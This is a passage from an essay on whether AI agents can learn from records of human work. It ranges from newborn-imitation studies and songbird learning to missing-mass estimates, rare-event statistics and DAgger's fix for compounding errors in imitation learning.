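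Something similar can happen in the accounts department. A clerk who can approve up to $50,000 clicks "approve" and the payment goes out. An agent whose login has a $10,000 limit clicks the same button and gets an error message. Another clerk walks over to Procurement to ask a question. The agent can't walk there, but it can send a message, so it should learn from the demonstration the clerk's aim of getting an answer.

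But the argument is much weaker for a language model than for a child, because a language model's output is text. If the record contains the word "Paris", the model should produce that same word, and it doesn't have to work out which muscles to move to say it. The same is true of tool calls. If the clerk's software logged a command that routes the invoice to Procurement, and the agent has the same command with the same permissions, then f_L and f_T are the same function and the agent can copy the action unchanged. Sutton's best example, which is about animals, also applies to robots, but it is much weaker for an agent that uses the same software as the people it learned from.

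Javed gave another example, which applies even to a learner's own records. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of their body's position, and at first they can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their twenty years of successful walking no longer determine the right movement, because their body has changed. Similarly, a new version of the accounting software could suddenly make years of recorded sessions out of date for an office agent.

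### Missing facts and local preferences

An agent with exactly the clerk's controls can still fail if the clerk knew something that the record leaves out. Suppose that for one invoice in five, a project manager phones the clerk to say that the work is unfinished. The clerk returns those invoices to the supplier, pays the rest, and is right every time. The software stores the invoice and the clerk's choice but not the phone call. A network that imitates the clerk perfectly, as far as the records allow, learns the policy

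π(a | o) = Σ_s p(s | o) π_E(a | s),

where s is the full state including the call, o is the part on record, and π_E is the clerk's own policy. If nothing on the invoice hints at the call, the network learns to return any invoice with a probability of 0.2 and pay it with a probability of 0.8. It reproduces the clerk's frequencies exactly and has no way to tell which invoices to return. It does what the clerk would have done in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. Paying every invoice without looking would manage 80%.

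More records of the same kind would not help, so the company has to record the calls or give the agent a way to ask the project manager.

Preferences cause a different problem, which can arise even when every fact about an invoice is on record. Suppose two companies receive identical bills that offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days and are otherwise due in thirty. One company pays at once to get the discount. The other is short of cash and waits. Each company's records show the right action for that company, but an agent trained on both still can't tell what to do at a third. One sentence in its instructions would be enough, but people are unlikely to write down a preference that every clerk in the office has picked up within a week.

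### Driving logs, teleoperation and recorded sessions

Engineers can narrow some of these gaps by choosing how they record. A car fitted with sensors can store its camera footage along with the driver's steering, braking and acceleration at each moment. Most of this log is ordinary driving on familiar roads, and all of it is paired with actions. Those actions are recorded in terms of the car's own controls, so they still apply if the same model of car later drives itself.

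Teleoperation addresses Javed's point about bodies even more directly. A person steers a robot's arms from a distance, and the log pairs the robot's camera images with the commands sent to its joints. The operator has already done the hard part, which is finding commands that work in a body unlike their own. The log also leaves out fewer of the facts behind the operator's choices if the operator sees only the robot's camera images. An operator in the same room may notice that a cup is hot or a shelf is loose, and that fact may be missing from the log, like the phone call in the earlier example.

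The equivalent for office work is a recorded software session, which pairs what was on the screen with the next click or keystroke. Cursor's autocomplete model, which Javed gives as an example of continual learning, trains on roughly this kind of data.

So if Sutton's claim is about what records exist, it is false. These logs contain many ordinary situations paired with actions, in the right format. The recorded actions may be wrong, since drivers speed and clerks may have gone on using the old $50,000 threshold for weeks after October. The logs also grow only while a person is doing the job. Once the agent takes over from the clerk, the only new demonstrations from that job are occasional corrections.

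### How rare are agent records in pretraining text?

Sessions can be recorded, but language models train mostly on text, which seems to contain few such records. Du, Gong and colleagues write in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (2026) that standard pretraining data lack enough high-quality records of agents using tools and working through tasks, and that this leaves agents brittle. They cite earlier work for this and give no count of their own.

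The web is full of programming problems with finished solutions, such as a program that finds the number closest to 8 in a sorted list. Du and colleagues turn a problem like this into a task in which the agent can't see the list and has to look up one position at a time. In their example, the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20. The agent looks up the third entry and gets 9, then the first and gets 2, then the second and gets 5, and answers 9. Many people have published the program, but hardly anybody would publish the sequence of lookups, which is what an agent has to produce.

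They used a language model to do the conversion and built about 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 task configurations, which take 44 steps on average to solve. DeepSeek-AI similarly built mock office tools. This is indirect evidence that real examples of office work are scarce, because a laboratory would be unlikely to invent office work if the web already held a good supply of real examples. Counting those examples would give better evidence, and researchers could try this with Olmo 3's public data.

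Du and colleagues complain that demonstrations made to fill the gap often follow hand-crafted patterns and cover only a narrow set of tasks, so they don't closely resemble a record of normal life.

### Do newborns imitate?

Sutton also appeals to nature, telling Patel that psychologists know of basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown which movements to make. Patel thought it was obvious that children copy their mothers' mouth movements. Psychologists have been arguing about nearly the same question since the 1970s.

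The positive case began with *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977). In the first experiment, an adult showed six infants, aged 12 to 17 days, three facial gestures and a finger movement. Volunteers watched videos of the infants without knowing which gesture the adult had shown, and judged which one the infant seemed to be imitating. Their judgments matched the adult's gesture more often than chance would explain. In the second experiment, 12 infants aged 16 to 21 days sucked a pacifier while they watched, which kept the adult from adjusting the gesture to the infant's movements. After the adult removed the pacifier, the infants stuck out their tongues more often if they had just seen a tongue than if they had seen an open mouth, and opened their mouths more often if they had seen an open mouth.

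Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran a much larger version, testing 106 infants at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age, with 64 in the main analysis. Each infant saw or heard 11 models for a minute each, made up of nine facial, hand and vocal gestures and two moving objects. The researchers could therefore compare how often an infant made a gesture after the matching model with how often it did so after each of the other ten. In 14 of the 36 combinations of gesture and age, infants made the gesture significantly more often after the match than after at least one other model, but in no combination did they make it significantly more often after the match than after all ten.

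When Oostenbroek and colleagues used only an open mouth as the control, as earlier studies commonly had, infants appeared to imitate a protruding tongue at 1 week and at 9 weeks. When they used a happy face instead, the effect disappeared. Infants may simply stick out their tongues at lively faces.

Thirteen researchers who had worked on newborn imitation, including Meltzoff, blamed the null result on the study's methods, and a reanalysis of the data followed. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) describes the reanalysis as statistically liberal and post hoc. But Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) filmed 42 newborns no more than three days old and reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* that the babies imitated tongue, head and finger gestures.

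In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues pooled 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but it varied a great deal between studies. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation, but the researchers' institution did. Davis and colleagues allow that some laboratories may be doing something right that nobody has written down. The effect may instead be an artifact of researchers' freedom in how they collect and analyze data. Because the effect depends on who runs the study, I think it is weak evidence, and I expect Sutton's side of this to hold up better.

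But the dispute matters less to his argument than it might seem. An infant can't see its own face, so Meltzoff and Moore proposed that a newborn compares how its movements feel with the gesture it saw to construct a match. Even on their account, the infant has to find the movement that produces the adult's gesture.

### Children, chimpanzees and needless steps

Older children do imitate, sometimes too much. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, studied 12 young chimpanzees in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Each watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The person first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then opened a door in the front and pulled the reward out. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear,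 so that anyone could see the hole led nowhere.

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box put the stick into the useless hole in a median of 59% of their insertions. When the same animals moved on to the clear box, the median fell to 6%. The children's medians were between 71% and 80%, regardless of which box they had or which came first.

The children may have thought they were playing a copying game, as some had said in a pilot study. To prevent this, Horner and Whiten had the experimenter leave the room and told the children to do whatever they thought necessary. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, guarded against this more thoroughly by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an accomplice open it while posing as a visitor. Most of the real visitors who watched,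 including adults, copied every needless step.

According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers have since confirmed the habit across cultures and found no sign of it in other primates. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes other claims about what makes humans special, calls this one the most compelling.

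Sutton would call copying a distraction. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that we should pay less attention to what sets us apart. But the chimpanzees' behavior with the opaque box suggests why copying is useful. If the learner can't see which steps matter, it is safest to repeat them all. People who live on cassava, a plant that contains cyanide, make it safe by following a long routine of cutting, soaking and drying, often with little idea of how the routine works. Similarly, a new clerk might enter every invoice number twice because everyone else does, without knowing the reason.

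An agent that learns from recorded sessions will copy the useless steps along with the useful ones, because the recordings don't show which steps were needed. If the clerks all open an old spreadsheet out of habit before they route an invoice, the agent will open it too.

### Songbirds

The zebra finch learns its song from both a record and experience. A young male memorizes an adult's song while still in the nest. At about 30 days old he begins to babble, then practices for four to six weeks, according to *An Automated Procedure for Evaluating Song Imitation*. Technology Networks' *Dopamine’s Role in Self-Driven Song Learning Revealed in Zebra Finches* puts the practice at up to 10,000 renditions a day. At that rate, a bird would need several hundred thousand attempts to master a song of three to seven syllables.

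Nobody rewards the bird for practising. *Correctness is its own reward* explains that researchers usually treat the practice as reinforcement learning in which the bird rewards itself by comparing what it hears with what it remembers. This comparison seems to have a physical counterpart in dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal that things went better or worse than expected. *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) treats song as a case of natural trial-and-error learning guided by this signal.

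*Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* describes older experiments that separated the two stages in white-crowned sparrows, which hear their tutors in spring and begin to sing in the fall. Sparrows that researchers isolated after the spring still developed normal songs. Those isolated before hearing a tutor did not, because they had no memory of a song to match. Sparrows deafened between the two stages also failed to develop normal songs, because they could not hear how close their singing came to the song they remembered.

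The finch's song learning is an example of the "Paris" argument. The tutor's song fixes y, and the bird spends weeks searching for u_L, the muscle commands that produce it. This supports Sutton on how the bird finds those commands but counts against him on the importance of the record, because the practice fails without a song to copy. A finch can also make a few hundred thousand bad attempts without harm, while no company will let an agent misroute that many invoices.

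### Hunting seals

Patel put the strongest human example to Sutton, which came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Someone who lives in the Arctic and wants to eat seal has to make the bait, find the animal, kill it, and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work this out alone. The group found a procedure that works over many generations. Each newcomer has to begin by imitating the elders and can make small changes afterwards.

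Sutton said he saw it the same way, but considered it a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error and prediction learning, because we were animals before we had language. Sequoia Capital's Alfred Lin later made a similar point, that school had given him 10,000 years of knowledge much faster than experience could have. Javed agreed that agents should learn from human culture, and would count their exposure to it as part of their experience.

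The two sides now agree about the facts but disagree about how much of intelligence the small thing on top accounts for. The answer depends on the job. A robot learning to walk across a frozen field needs what the squirrel has, and no records contain that for the robot's particular legs unless somebody has steered a similar robot. An invoice agent needs almost none of it, because its job consists of thresholds, approvals and customs that other people worked out, much like the procedure for preparing seal meat. It acts through tool calls, which it can copy exactly from records.

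Sutton's claim holds only for the agent's own stream of experience. Once an agent works alone, it seldom sees the right action for its situation. Records of other people's work contain right actions for ordinary situations, but an agent can safely copy one only if it has the same controls, sees the facts that the person relied on, and works for someone who wants the same thing. An agent copying September's invoice records would have had the same controls, but it would still have sent the $45,000 bill to the wrong desk in November.

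## How much of what an agent will meet can a finite dataset contain?

An agent that copies clerks' records can copy only what the clerks did in situations they met. A company with a million recorded invoices could still receive one unlike any of them, perhaps from a supplier that bills in two currencies and has just merged with a competitor. Separately, the agent may be too small to hold everything in the dataset. Sutton and his colleagues have written mainly about the size of the agent. Statisticians have a simple way to estimate what a dataset lacks.

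### The big world hypothesis

In a 2024 paper, which Jeen quotes, Javed and Sutton propose the big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. The agent must rely on approximations because it can't perceive the full state of the world or represent the best action for every state. Javed had presented the idea earlier in a talk. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, wrote in a summary (2023) that the agent would fall short "even in the limit of infinite data", since extra records don't help an agent that can't store what they contain. In the talk, Javed argued that algorithms that work well when a network has more weights than it needs can fail when it has too few. He favored algorithms that need little computation and learn continually.

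Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the hypothesis is obvious because the world contains many other agents. An agent could hardly hold an exact model of one other agent as complex as itself, let alone of the people at several thousand suppliers. He added that other people's minds matter to us. For example, he was talking to investors about investing, so he cared what they were thinking.

Javed and Sutton give two reasons to doubt that faster computers will close the gap, according to Jeen. First, more computing power also brings sharper sensors, whose output is harder to simulate. Jeen notes that a phone camera can produce more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Second, more computing power makes the other agents more complex. A simulated game of Go against a beginner can treat the beginner's moves as roughly random, but simulating a game against AlphaZero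 requires a full model of AlphaZero's policy.

Neither reason shows how much of the world matters for a particular job. The part that affects the right action can be small even when the world is enormous. A sharper scan of the $45,000 invoice has more pixels but the same supplier and amount, and a Go player can find good replies to AlphaZero without predicting its every move.

People who reject the big world hypothesis think real problems have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can represent. The October rule, for instance, is one sentence long and determines where most consulting invoices are routed. Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, who think that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. They observed that the internal representations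 of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and they offer three explanations: fewer functions can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks are biased toward simple functions. Jeen infers that if this is right, an agent trained in a learned simulation of the world could eventually transfer to the real one without practicing there.

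Networks that learn from much the same internet data may share the same gaps. For example, they may all lack one company's October memo. Jeen expects the world to stay big in the short run and get smaller in the long run, but does not guess how small.

### A small agent in a fixed world

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turned the hypothesis into mathematics. Their agent keeps a memory that it updates after each observation, and the memory can hold at most c units of information about the past. They measure how far the agent's predictions fall short of the best predictions anyone could make from the entire history. In a big world, they propose, the lowest error that an agent of capacity c can reach should shrink as a power of c:

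L(c) ∝ 1/c^k.

If k = 1, increasing an agent's capacity tenfold cuts its error to a tenth, however large the agent already was. In the usual test environments for continual learning, error instead falls exponentially as capacity grows, so a moderately large agent gains almost nothing from more capacity.

Kumar and colleagues also want a test environment in which the best agent of limited size never stops learning. This can happen even if the world follows fixed rules. For example, a company might have 10,000 suppliers whose rules never change, and an invoice agent with room for the rules of only 100. If only 100 suppliers are active in any given month, the agent does best by replacing the rules for last month's suppliers with those for this month's. If invoices arrive at random from all the suppliers equally, it can learn the rules for any 100 and stop, because any other 100 would also cover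 1% of invoices. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that environments of this second type may exist, but think they don't reflect reality.

So continual learning is worthwhile for a small agent in a big world only if recent experience indicates what is coming next. Sutton seems to assume this when he says the agent needs an approximation tuned to the part of the world it is in.

Kumar and colleagues use Rule 110 as an example of a big world. It is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its two neighbors. The rule fits in a table with eight entries, but with a long enough row it can carry out any computation. Kumar and colleagues showed a neural network part of the row and had it predict what came next. The error fell roughly as a power of the network's depth. Simple laws may not be enough to make the world manageable, since someone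 who knows Rule 110 perfectly still can't predict the visible cells for long while hidden ones keep affecting them. Similarly, an agent may know every rule at the company and still not know what a project manager said on the phone.

### An agent inside its own world

Lewandowski later objected to imposing the limit on capacity by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that an information limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that it restricts the benefit of building larger agents. The paper instead derives a limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world.

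Their world is a computer that can run any program, and each location in it changes according to its immediate surroundings. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and the colors of its eight neighbors. An agent in this world is an automaton, a simple machine that occupies a finite patch of the grid. Some of its cells receive input, some produce output, and others hold its internal state, which corresponds to a network's weights. The agent runs by the same update rule as the rest of the grid.

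Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton is equivalent to an agent that interacts with an environment of infinitely many states and observes only part of it. They also prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so however large the agent is, there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. This result is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether any of those sequences would matter to an accounts department.

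They then propose a goal for which extra capacity always helps, which they call *interactivity*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If "past" and "future" stand for the agent's inputs and outputs before and after the present moment, up to some horizon, then

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

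An agent that repeats one action forever scores about zero, because a short program can describe its future even without its past. An agent that chooses actions by flipping coins also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires complicated behavior that the agent's past makes predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest, speculatively by their own account, that the score measures an agent's capability for continually adaptive behavior. However, a machine that plays a long random recording in a loop would also score well without adapting to anything.

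K cannot be computed in general, so the paper approximates it with prediction errors. It takes the squared errors of a predictor whose weights stay fixed from now on and subtracts those of a copy that keeps learning. The paper proves that an agent that maximizes this difference is limited by its capacity, and that it does worse than it could if it stops learning. The claim about stopping follows almost directly from the definition, since a predictor that has stopped learning is identical to the fixed one and the difference is zero. An agent that aims to route invoices correctly has a different goal, so the theorem does not show that it must keep learning.

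In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing behavior that was new but learnable. A deep linear network, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, sustained its interactivity, and its actions settled into a slowly changing wave. A network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear network deeper raised its score a lot, while making it wider helped only a little. These results give some reason to doubt that a standard nonlinear network will keep learning indefinitely. But the predictor was linear in both cases, which may have favored a linear policy, and the task included no outside world.

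These results establish that a finite agent can never cover everything, but they don't show how much of a given job a given dataset fails to cover.

### Estimating the missing mass

If we sort a company's recorded situations into kinds, we can estimate the probability that the next situation the agent meets will be of a kind the records lack. This probability is called the *missing mass*, and the number of kinds that appear only once in the records is a good clue to its size.

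Let p_j be the probability that a situation is of kind j, and treat the n records as independent draws. Kind j is absent from all of them with probability (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected missing mass is

E[M_n] = Σ_j p_j (1 − p_j)^n.

Nobody knows the p_j. But kind j appears exactly once with probability n p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1). If N_1 is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

E[N_1] / n = Σ_j p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1) = E[M_(n−1)].

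On average, then, the number of these singletons divided by the number of records equals the missing mass for a dataset with one fewer record, which makes no practical difference when there are a million. This ratio is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

We can also see this without the algebra. If we remove one record from the dataset, the remaining records contain no other of its kind exactly when that record was a singleton. Repeating this for every record gives the share of records whose kind would have been new, given the rest of the dataset.

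If a company has 1,000,000 records and 80,000 of them are singletons, the missing mass is about 8%. That might sound tolerable, but an agent's task often involves many situations in a row. If a task consists of 50 independent situations, the agent gets through it without meeting an unseen kind with probability

0.92^50 ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5% of the time. On average it meets four.

Real situations are not independent. An unusual supplier tends to come with an unusual contract and an unusual invoice, so unfamiliar situations are concentrated in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, where the situations in a task are either all familiar or all new, 92% of tasks would contain no unseen kinds. The true figure for most jobs is probably between 1.5% and 92%, and a company would have to look at whole tasks to narrow that range. The agent may also generalize correctly to an unseen kind, although a mistake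 early in a task can lead to more unfamiliar situations.

Errors in the records can distort the estimate. If the software saves every invoice twice, for example, there are no singletons and the estimated missing mass is zero. The estimate also doesn't account for distribution shift, such as the October change.

### Why more data helps slowly

Suppose a job has 1,000 kinds of situation, all equally common. After 1,000 records, the missing mass (the chance that the next situation is of a kind not yet recorded) is about 37%, and after 10,000 it is below 0.005%. In a job like this, collecting more data soon covers nearly all the situations an agent will meet.

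Most work is probably not like this. A few kinds of situation make up much of the day, and a long list of others each turn up rarely, with still rarer ones behind them. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on, then the number of kinds in the data grows roughly as the square root of the number of records:

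K(n) = c√n.

Each new record adds a kind with a probability equal to the missing mass, so the missing mass is the rate at which K grows:

M_n ≈ dK/dn = c / (2√n).

Ten times as much data therefore divides the missing mass by √10, or about 3.2. In the example above, a missing mass of 8% at a million records implies 160,000 kinds, half of which appear only once. If the square-root pattern continues, the figures change as follows.

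| Records | Kinds seen | Missing mass | Chance that a 50-situation task avoids unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 160,000 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 10 million | 506,000 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 100 million | 1.6 million | 0.8% | 67% |
| 1 billion | 5.1 million | 0.25% | 88% |
| 10 billion | 16 million | 0.08% | 96% |

A very large company might collect ten million records of its own invoices, but it is unlikely to collect ten billion. Pooling records from many companies would reach ten billion sooner, but each company has its own thresholds and customs, so the pool would also contain more kinds of cases.

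The square root is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If the number of kinds grew as n^0.8, ten times the data would cut the missing mass only 1.6-fold. A company can check the assumption against its own records by counting the kinds in a random half and then in the whole. If the square-root pattern holds, the whole will contain about 1.4 times as many kinds as the half.

### What counts as a kind?

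All these figures depend on how finely somebody chooses to distinguish situations before counting. If two invoices are of the same kind only when they match in supplier, amount, date and wording, nearly every record is a singleton and the missing mass is close to 100%. If the only distinctions are services or goods, above or below $25,000, and approved or unapproved supplier, there are eight kinds. The same million records would almost certainly contain all eight, and the missing mass would be about zero.

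Agents face an extreme version of this problem because they act on their whole history of observations and actions. After a few dozen steps, almost any history is new. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this costs. Suppose an agent acts perfectly after every history it has seen and arbitrarily after the rest, and let d be the share of its time that it spends in unseen histories. Their bound on the reward it loses then reduces to

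loss ≤ d × V_max / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the most reward it could possibly collect and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.98, rewards matter over roughly the next 50 steps, and 1/(1 − γ) is 50. If d is 8%, the bound comes to four times V_max, so it guarantees nothing. At 0.8%, the agent loses at most 40% of V_max. The bound covers the worst case, and an agent that often guesses right would do much better.

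Mustakim and Lehnert address this with an abstraction, a function that sorts histories into a limited number of abstract states. Their example is the children's game of hot and cold, in which an agent moves around an infinite grid looking for a goal and learns after each move only whether it got warmer or colder. The agent could never finish learning the best move for every position. But its last few moves and the responses to them are enough to find the goal in close to the shortest time, and they are equally useful at any distance from it. Mustakim and Lehnert computed policies for starting points within three steps of the goal and tested them from farther away. A policy that used the last four steps chose far fewer wrong moves than one that used only the last one or two.

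With four possible moves and two possible responses, there are at most 64 different two-step memories and 4,096 four-step ones. The shorter memory needs less training to cover but merges cases that call for different moves. Mustakim and Lehnert show that the expected loss can therefore be U-shaped in the number of abstract states. It is high when there are too few states to tell those cases apart, and rises again when there are so many that the agent enters states after deployment that it never learned about.

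They also put a number on the second danger. Suppose there are S abstract states, training lasts T steps, and nothing is known about how often the agent visits each state in training or in deployment. Part of their bound is then

(S − 1) / (T + S − 1),

which is the share of deployment that the agent can expect to spend in states missing from its training. For 1,000 steps and 101 states, it is 9%. For 10,001 states, it is 91%. The formula treats the frequencies in deployment as unrelated to those in training. If they were the same, a similar calculation for 101 states would give only 0.8%, and this is about what a Good-Turing estimate from the training records would report. Distribution shift would make the true figure eleven times as large, and nothing in the records would reveal it.

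Merging cases is safe only if they call for the same action. Until October, the company could treat consulting invoices for $20,000 and $30,000 the same way. An agent that had learned to merge them would have misrouted the larger one in November, and a count of the kinds of cases based on the same merging would not have risen.

Which states can be merged also depends on how the agent behaved while it was learning. Mustakim and Lehnert describe a corridor with a reward at the left end. An agent that always walks right never finds the reward, so its experience gives it no reason to distinguish between positions. The whole corridor can then be merged into one abstract state, whereas an agent that walks left needs at least two.

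This is also where the two sides of the big world debate come closest to a testable question. If a small set of distinctions determines the right action in a job, a finite dataset can cover that job, however large the world is. Hot and cold is such a job by construction, and invoice routing comes close as long as the rules don't change. For most jobs, nobody has written down the distinctions, and a neural network learns its own in a form that people can't easily read or count.

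### Rare events

Sometimes the concern is whether a dataset contains one particular kind of situation, such as a fraud scheme or a child running into the road. If the situation occurs in each record with probability p, the chance that it is absent from n independent records is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It implies that a dataset must have about 3/p records for a 95% chance of including the situation, and that if the situation is absent from n records, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n.

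A company needs about 300,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of recording at least one example of something that happens once in 100,000 invoices. If something has not happened in n records, the company can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n. If a certain fraud never appears in a million records, that limit is three per million. Even at that low rate, the expected loss from a fraud that would cost $10 million is $30 per invoice.

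If the rule holds for every kind absent from a million records, each has a probability of at most about three per million, and it takes more than 25,000 such kinds to make up the 8% missing mass. Engineers could write examples of a few hundred of these kinds by hand, but they could hardly think of them all.

The best-known calculation of this sort concerns self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car's chance of getting through a mile without a fatal failure is R, the number of failure-free miles needed for a confidence level C is

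n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For C = 95%, the numerator is about −3, and the formula becomes the rule of three. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own with no deaths. By the same rule, that record could rule out only death rates above roughly 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to rule out a higher rate.

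The figure of 275 million is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Measuring the death rate of a safer car would take even longer because deaths would be rarer. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

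Even 275 million miles would be evidence only about the car and roads tested. Over 12.5 years, the developers would almost certainly change the software and take the cars to a city with different weather, and after either change they could no longer simply add the new miles to the old ones.

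## What happens when an imitator reaches a state its demonstrations lack?

An agent brings about many of its situations itself, but a missing-mass estimate treats them as if they arrived regardless of what the agent does. If the agent opens the wrong purchase order, it spends the next few steps in states a competent clerk would rarely reach, and recordings of competent clerks don't show how to recover.

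The objection that training data can't cover every situation an agent meets is about as old as imitation learning, which trains a policy to predict an expert's action from demonstrations. The simplest version is also called behavior cloning. Better experts make fewer mistakes, so their demonstrations contain fewer examples of how to recover from one.

### How one error leads to another

Suppose the clerks always check that a supplier is approved before they open the purchase order, and an agent learns from several thousand of their sessions. On one invoice, the agent skips the check. Its history now shows an open purchase order without a supplier check, which never happened in the clerks' sessions, so the demonstrations don't determine what the agent does next. The network might treat the open purchase order as a sign that the supplier passed, because that was true in every session it learned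 from. The agent then moves on to the budget, and its history becomes even less like the demonstrations. A clerk who noticed the omission would go back and run the check, but the demonstrations don't include this correction because the clerks never skipped the check.

A language-model agent also reads its own earlier output at every step, so both its writing and its actions can lead it away from the demonstrations. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in programming agents trained to fix software bugs by imitating Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the imitators and the expert on ten problems, converted each history into a list of 4,096 numbers, and compared the two sets turn by turn. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising after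 that. Some of this drift may be harmless, since an imitator can reach the same fix through different steps.

### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much harm such errors can do. Suppose a task has H steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the imitator departs from the expert's action with probability ε in states the expert visits. Until its first error, the imitator is in states the expert could have reached, so ε applies. After that, its error rate could be anything, and in the worst case every remaining step carries a penalty of 1.

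Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and H − t + 1 steps are then lost, counting the error itself. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

Σ_t ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ ε H(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH².

The bound also holds if ε is only an average over the steps, because the chance of any error during the task is still at most εH, and an error can't add more than H to the total loss.

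If an agent has an error rate of 0.001 per step and returns to familiar states immediately after each error, it averages 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes on a 100-step task. If it instead gets every step wrong after its first error, it averages about 4.9 mistakes. It still completes more than 90% of its tasks without error, but in the rest it gets about half the steps wrong on average. On a 200-step task, the agent that recovers averages 0.2 mistakes, and the one that doesn't averages about 19.

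Most real tasks fall between these extremes. If the agent has a one in five chance of recovering at each step, an error lasts about five steps and the total is about 0.5. Engineers who test an imitator on held-out demonstrations measure its error rate on the expert's states, which is 0.001 in all three cases.

### Collecting data where the learner goes

More demonstrations lower ε, but they may add almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the learner's policy determines which states are visited and the expert supplies only the actions.

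1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂_1.
2. In round i, build a mixed policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, which lets the expert π* act with probability β_i and the learner act otherwise.
3. Run π_i through the task several times and record every state s it reaches.
4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, which gives a new set D_i of pairs (s, π*(s)).
5. Add D_i to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
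6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on all of D.
7. After N rounds, return whichever policy does best in validation.

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations and the learner chooses every action from the second round on. When the invoice agent skips the supplier check, a clerk looks at the resulting history and enters "run the check now". The training data then includes a history that no clerk would have produced, labeled with the correct action.

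The guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let u be the most that a wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs at rate ε in the states *it* reaches then has an extra cost of at most

u × H × ε.

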